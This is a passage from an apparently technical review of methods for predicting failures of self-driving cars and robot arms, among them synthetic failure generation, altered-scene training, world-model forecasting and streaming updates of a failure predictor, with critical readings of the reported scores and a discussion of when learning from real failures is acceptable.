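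The researchers then trained a generative model on the failures they had found to produce new, similar runs, and it yielded about a thousand times as many failures as random simulation did. These extra failures could help train a failure predictor, although the study did not train one. If one random run in 10,000 fails, collecting 1,000 failures would take ten million random runs, but only about 10,000 runs from such a model. The model also estimates how probable each failure is in ordinary traffic, so engineers can give common failures more weight.

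The failures fell into four groups, defined by whether there was low sun or heavy rain and whether the cars' speeds were similar or very different. A typical failure in rain was about twice as probable as one in direct sun. But these probabilities and the figure of 1,250 miles depend on the settings chosen for the simulation, which make it rain in about 42 per cent of runs and always keep the sun above the horizon.

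A search of this kind cannot find failures caused by snow, pedestrians or roadworks if none of the 426 numbers can produce those conditions. It can also find failures that the real car would not have. The simulator did not model radar, which most cars with OpenPilot used, and the researchers acknowledge that radar might have prevented some of the crashes. Even within the simulated conditions, the copying may never reach a kind of failure that none of the starting runs comes near.

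### Synthetic failures for robot arms

Engineers can also create failures by altering successful runs. *AHA* (Duan, Pumacay et al., 2024) introduces FailGen, a program that takes demonstrations of simulated tasks, each stored as a series of key gripper positions, and changes them in one of seven ways. The gripper can fail to close, loosen its hold on the way, arrive in the wrong place or at the wrong angle, or skip a necessary turn. The robot can also do the steps in the wrong order or handle the wrong object. The simulator's success test identifies which changes make the task fail.

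FailGen produced about 49,000 examples from 79 tasks. Each contains camera images, a question about whether the current step succeeded, and an answer that explains any failure. Duan and colleagues trained a vision-language model, also called AHA, on these examples and on ordinary questions about pictures. The model judges a step after the robot has carried it out, so it doesn't forecast failures. The team compared AHA with OpenAI's general model GPT-4o on three sets of tasks that were absent from AHA's training.

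| Test | AHA | GPT-4o with five examples | GPT-4o without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten new tasks in the same simulator | 70.2% | 61.1% | 50.0% |
| Four tasks in another simulator | 100% | 97.1% | 68.8% |
| Seven tasks on a real robot | 64.3% | 57.1% | 55.4% |

The figures are shares of correct yes-or-no answers, and they may not measure false alarms at all. Three other general models scored exactly zero on the real-robot test, which could happen if every case was a failure and the models always answered "yes", although the scoring may instead have rejected the form of their answers. If the test contained only failures, AHA missed about 36 per cent of them, and a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100 per cent.

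The perfect score in the second simulator is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only 130 questions, about failures that FailGen generated too. The test changed the tasks and scenery but kept the same seven kinds of failure. Accuracy was much lower on the real robot, whose failures came from another source. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations stay close to the failures in its training data, and they suggest adding variety by sampling failures from trained policies.

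That suggestion addresses a problem with any scripted failure, which is that the controller may rarely fail that way. A failure predictor should learn a particular controller's errors, and nobody knows how often a given policy fails to close its gripper. If the policy mostly fails by freezing halfway, 49,000 examples of other failures may not help much.

### Altered scenes that make a policy fail

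In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) altered the conditions and let the policy make its own mistakes. In simulation, they added an irrelevant object to the scene, out of the arm's way, or reworded the instruction using ChatGPT, then ran the policy again and recorded the outcome. Their predictor, much like SAFE, is a small network that takes the policy's activations as input. They used the altered runs to train it and to set its alarm threshold.

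For the policy π₀, 452 ordinary training runs contained 16 failures, while 87 altered runs contained 15. Adding the altered runs nearly doubled the number of failures while increasing the number of runs by only about a fifth. The researchers discarded runs that were too similar to earlier ones and collected successes and failures separately, so 15 in 87 is not the policy's natural failure rate.

The predictor was tested on LIBERO-Plus and on a real Franka arm with new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The thresholds were set to target false alarms in 10 per cent of successful runs.

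| Test | Alarm in every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulation | 0.527 | 0.807 | 0.895 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.831 | 0.877 | 0.942 |
| π₀, real arm | 0.732 | 0.169 | 0.303 |
| π₀-FAST, real arm | 0.765 | 0.627 | 0.686 |

Training on altered runs helped in all four tests, but on the real arm both predictors did worse than a rule that raises an alarm in every run. That rule scores well only because most of the real runs failed (judging by its F1 scores, about 58 per cent for π₀ and 62 per cent for π₀-FAST). When scores were averaged over targets from 10 to 90 per cent, however, SAFECAST beat the rule for π₀-FAST (0.805 against 0.765), though not for π₀ (0.541 against 0.732). There was also little real training data, with 44 ordinary runs and 32 altered ones for π₀.

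A predictor trained in simulation can partly make up for this scarcity. With thresholds set from altered runs on the real arm, it averaged an F1 of 0.523, compared with 0.478 for a predictor trained only on real runs. A predictor that always raised an alarm would score higher than both.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report an area under the ROC curve, but they add it up only over the thresholds they tested and average the partial sums. A value such as 0.447 for π₀ in simulation therefore doesn't mean the predictor did worse than guessing. A predictor that raises more alarms can also gain area without ranking any better. The method with the best F1 doesn't always have the largest area. For π₀, combining extra objects with reworded instructions gave the best F1, but its area was 0.282, compared with 0.469 for extra objects alone.

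LIBERO-Plus alters scenes in seven ways, and only two of them, the layout of objects and the wording of instructions, resemble the alterations used in training. The simulated gains are therefore some evidence that created failures help with kinds of changes not used in training. However, when the researchers added new lighting, table textures and further rewordings, the pooled data generally gave worse results than the two simple alterations. They warn that performance may still fall when the robot meets changes unlike those they created.

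Engineers can only create failures that they think of and can imitate well enough. For example, they can lay artificial snow over a kerb to learn how an obstacle detector behaves there, which logs from clear paths could not show. But they have to think of snow first, and the artificial snow has to mislead the detector in the same way as real snow.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) predicts failures using a learned world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after given actions. At each moment, the model predicts a compressed description of the scene after the policy's planned actions, and a second network turns the sequence of predictions into a failure score. The second network learns from recorded runs labelled only as successes or failures, so *Foresight* doesn't use the world model to create new failures to learn from.

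The world model may make failure prediction less dependent on the policy. Its features describe the scene, so unlike the policy's activations, they need not change meaning when engineers retrain the policy. Foresight did well on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of long simulated household tasks that average more than 8,500 steps. Its AUROC was 0.76 and its balanced accuracy 0.78, while the best competing methods reached 0.72 and 0.64. These figures are weak evidence about new conditions, because the training and test runs came from the same benchmark. They also use the highest score in each run, so a predictor can do better by tracking elapsed time.

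### A predictor that learns from every episode

After deployment, each finished episode gives one new label, success or failure. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (SFF), Jadhav and colleagues use it immediately. They start with an ordinary predictor trained in advance on a VLA's activations. Each time the policy plans its next actions, the predictor's hidden layers turn the activations into 128 numbers. Appending a constant and the share of the time limit already used gives a list *z* of 130 numbers. The last layer is linear, so the score is *s* = θ·*z*, where θ is the layer's 130 weights.

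SFF keeps the hidden layers fixed and recalculates only θ. After episode *e*, it finds the weights that minimise

Σₖ (ρᵉ⁻ᵏ / *n*ₖ) Σ_c (*y*ₖ − θ·*z*_c)² + *a*‖θ − θ̄‖² + δ‖θ‖².

The first sum runs over all episodes *k* up to *e*, and the second over the *n*ₖ moments *c* in episode *k* at which the policy planned. The outcome *y*ₖ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Dividing by *n*ₖ gives every episode the same weight, so long failed episodes don't dominate. The factor ρ, slightly below 1, makes old episodes count for less. The term with *a* pulls the weights towards θ̄, their values before deployment, and the small δ keeps the calculation stable.

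For example, suppose *z* is a single number that is always 1, the original weight θ̄ is 0.2, *a* is 10, and ρ and δ are left out. If four of the first five episodes fail, the new weight is (4 + 10 × 0.2) / (5 + 10) = 0.4. After 40 failures in 50 episodes, it is 42/60 = 0.7. Without the pull, it would be 0.8 in both cases. The pull makes the original weight count like ten earlier episodes, so its effect shrinks as new outcomes accumulate.

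The minimum has an exact solution:

θₑ = (*A*ₑ + (*a* + δ)*I*)⁻¹ (*b*ₑ + *a*θ̄),

where *I* is the identity matrix, *A*ₑ = ρ*A*ₑ₋₁ + Σ_c *z*_c*z*_cᵀ/*n*ₑ and *b*ₑ = ρ*b*ₑ₋₁ + *y*ₑ Σ_c *z*_c/*n*ₑ. The robot needs to store only these running sums, which do not grow, and can delete the episodes. On one core of a small onboard computer, SFF took about 2 milliseconds each time the policy planned. Retraining on all stored data took up to 13.8 seconds.

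Jadhav and colleagues had first tried to train the whole network during deployment, but its hidden weights changed by less than 3 per cent and the network never ranked failures clearly better than a frozen predictor. Discounting old episodes also made little difference. With ρ at 0.999, an episode's weight takes almost 700 episodes to halve, and removing the discount changed the simulated AUROCs by at most 0.004, so the benefit came from accumulating outcomes.

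The alarm threshold τ also moves, but only after successful episodes, since only those can contain a false alarm. If *M* is the highest score in the episode, the rule is

τ ← τ + η(**1**[*M* > τ] − α),

where **1**[*M* > τ] is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 if not. With a step η of 0.05 and a target α of 10 per cent, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005. These movements balance when one success in ten raises an alarm. When the researchers moved the threshold after failures as well, correct alarms pushed it up too. In the tasks used to design SFF, it then caught only 29 per cent of failures by the end of the episode, compared with 94 per cent under the success-only rule.

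The rule guarantees that the overall false-alarm rate after *N* successes is within 21/*N* of the target. That margin is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes, but after 100 it is 21 points, which is too wide to limit the rate much. In simulation, the rate was between 8 and 9 per cent overall, but between 19 and 37 per cent when the lighting and the objects changed together.

### Results after unannounced changes

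The simulated tests used SmolVLA, a small VLA, and changed the conditions every 60 episodes without signalling the change to the predictors. The researchers dimmed the light, recoloured objects, moved the camera or imitated wear on the robot. They fixed SFF's settings before the tests and measured AUROC over episodes 21 to 60 after each change, with their usual correction for elapsed time.

| Test suite | Frozen predictor | SFF | Reset when a change is detected | Novelty score |
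|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 0.707 | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.663 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.748 | 0.672 | 0.805 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.759 | 0.796 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, new seeds | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.671 | 0.756 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, another policy | 0.663 | 0.656 | 0.632 | 0.629 |

SFF beat the frozen predictor on four of the five suites, by 0.02 to 0.05. On LIBERO-10, which the researchers had named in advance as the main test, the 95 per cent interval for the gain just reaches zero. Resetting the predictor did worse than leaving it alone, probably because the predictor then loses most of what it has learned and has few recent episodes to relearn from.

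The novelty score, which needs no failures, clearly beat SFF on LIBERO-Goal. In a later check with a single random seed, a score based on the agreement between successive plans matched or beat SFF on four suites. That score needs no outcomes, so the case for learning after deployment is weaker in simulation than the comparison with a frozen predictor suggests.

The evidence from real robots is stronger in that the gains were larger. Jadhav and colleagues used 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on SO-101 arms, and a person judged each run. They trained each predictor on ten runs of one task, used five more to set its threshold, and later switched to another task or policy version without warning. The table gives AUROCs before and after the switch. The reset predictor had an advantage because it was given the time of the switch.

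| VLA | Frozen, before | Frozen, after | Full reset, after | SFF, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.565 | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| π₀.₅ | 0.723 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| π₀ | 0.582 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 0.608 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| Average | 0.620 | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

Most of the frozen predictor's average decline comes from π₀.₅, and there was no decline for π₀. The predictor, trained on ten runs, was also weak to begin with, so the fall from 0.62 to 0.536 may not be typical of one trained on hundreds.

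SFF needed time to improve after a switch. It and the frozen predictor both averaged 0.53 in the first ten runs, but in runs 21 to 30 SFF reached 0.71 and the frozen predictor 0.51. On the original task, where nothing had changed, SFF averaged 0.56 and the frozen predictor 0.62, because SFF learned from a few new outcomes that added more noise than information.

An AUROC of 0.656 is still weak. If the scores of failures and successes followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that gave false alarms in 10 per cent of successful runs would catch about 24 per cent of failures. At an AUROC of 0.536, it would catch about 12 per cent. Five calibration runs are too few to set a 10 per cent threshold, so the real runs cannot show the actual false-alarm rate. The researchers also tested SFF on replayed recordings, so no robot has yet acted on its alarms.

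### Retraining on human interventions

Other researchers update the predictor in rounds. Jadhav and colleagues give three examples, called Sirius, Sirius-RM and Sirius-Fleet. In each round, these systems use the latest takeovers by people to train both the policy and the models that predict its failures. Liu and colleagues write that Sirius-RM, the 2024 monitor, simulates the policy's future behaviour with a learned model of how the scene changes.

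An intervention can provide a label before any damage is done, unlike an episode's outcome. For example, if a person takes the controls as a robot arm tips a jug, the takeover marks the dangerous moment and keeps the jug from breaking. But these labels have the same faults as those from disengagements.

A predictor updated in rounds also stays fixed between them. Jadhav and colleagues tested this approach using outcomes instead of interventions, retraining a predictor on all past runs after every 20. On the real arms it averaged 0.625 after a switch, between the full reset and SFF. The difference from SFF was only 0.031, so engineers might prefer rounds because they can inspect the new labels and test each version before using it, whereas a predictor that updates after every episode may change within hours.

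### Harms that allow learning by failure

A predictor that learns from new failures after deployment can learn only as fast as those failures occur, so it learns more slowly on robots that rarely fail. Jadhav and colleagues chose the strength of their simulated changes to bring the failure rate as close as they could to 40 per cent. At that rate, 20 episodes contain about eight failures. A robot that fails once in 100 attempts would need about 800 attempts to fail eight times, and one that fails once in 10,000 would need about 80,000.

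The predictor also needs correct records of each outcome. When Jadhav and colleagues reversed a fifth of the outcomes at random, SFF's average AUROC on the real arms fell by 0.036, nearly a third of its gain over the frozen predictor. Hiding half of the outcomes lowered it by 0.060, and delaying each by five episodes lowered it by 0.021. An automatic judge's mistakes might do more harm than random ones because they follow a pattern. If the judge records a success whenever a cube hovers just above a tray, the predictor will learn to count those cases as successes too.

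When an alarm stops the robot, whether it would have failed is also unknown. In one simulated check, half of the alarms ended the episode without a label, and SFF's AUROC changed by between −0.019 and +0.006. The change was small, but the policy in those tests failed often enough to leave plenty of other examples.

If a robot would be working anyway, its predictor can learn from failures that would have happened regardless. The failures are additional when engineers send a robot into new conditions because they expect its predictor to adapt. The engineers then have to decide whether about eight failures, and perhaps many more, are acceptable for a predictor that may still miss most of the later ones.

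A warehouse arm can usually learn from its missed parcels after deployment. At a miss rate of about 2 per cent, it will have about eight misses in 400 picks. Most misses just require a second attempt, the system records each result, and even a weak ranking of picks by risk can save time over millions of picks. The same reasoning applies to a delivery robot that gets stuck where someone can free it, or an arm that folds a towel badly.

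Learning from broken goods is a harder case, but it may be reasonable if the owner has agreed to the losses and the goods are cheap to replace. SFF's label is only 0 or 1, however, so dropping a towel counts the same as dropping a kettle of hot water. Engineers could give serious failures more weight, although Jadhav and colleagues did not test this.

Waiting for collisions with people in order to learn from them is unacceptable, because the people hurt have not agreed to the risk and the predictor adds no protection until enough of them have been hurt. Engineers have to train the predictor on milder events instead, such as takeovers, hard braking, or perception errors that a better sensor reveals. These events help only if they share a cause with the collisions.

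Sharing outcomes across a fleet would shorten the wait if a new condition reached the vehicles one after another. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars met dark traffic lights across the city within a few hours, so outcomes from the first cars would have come too late for many of the others.
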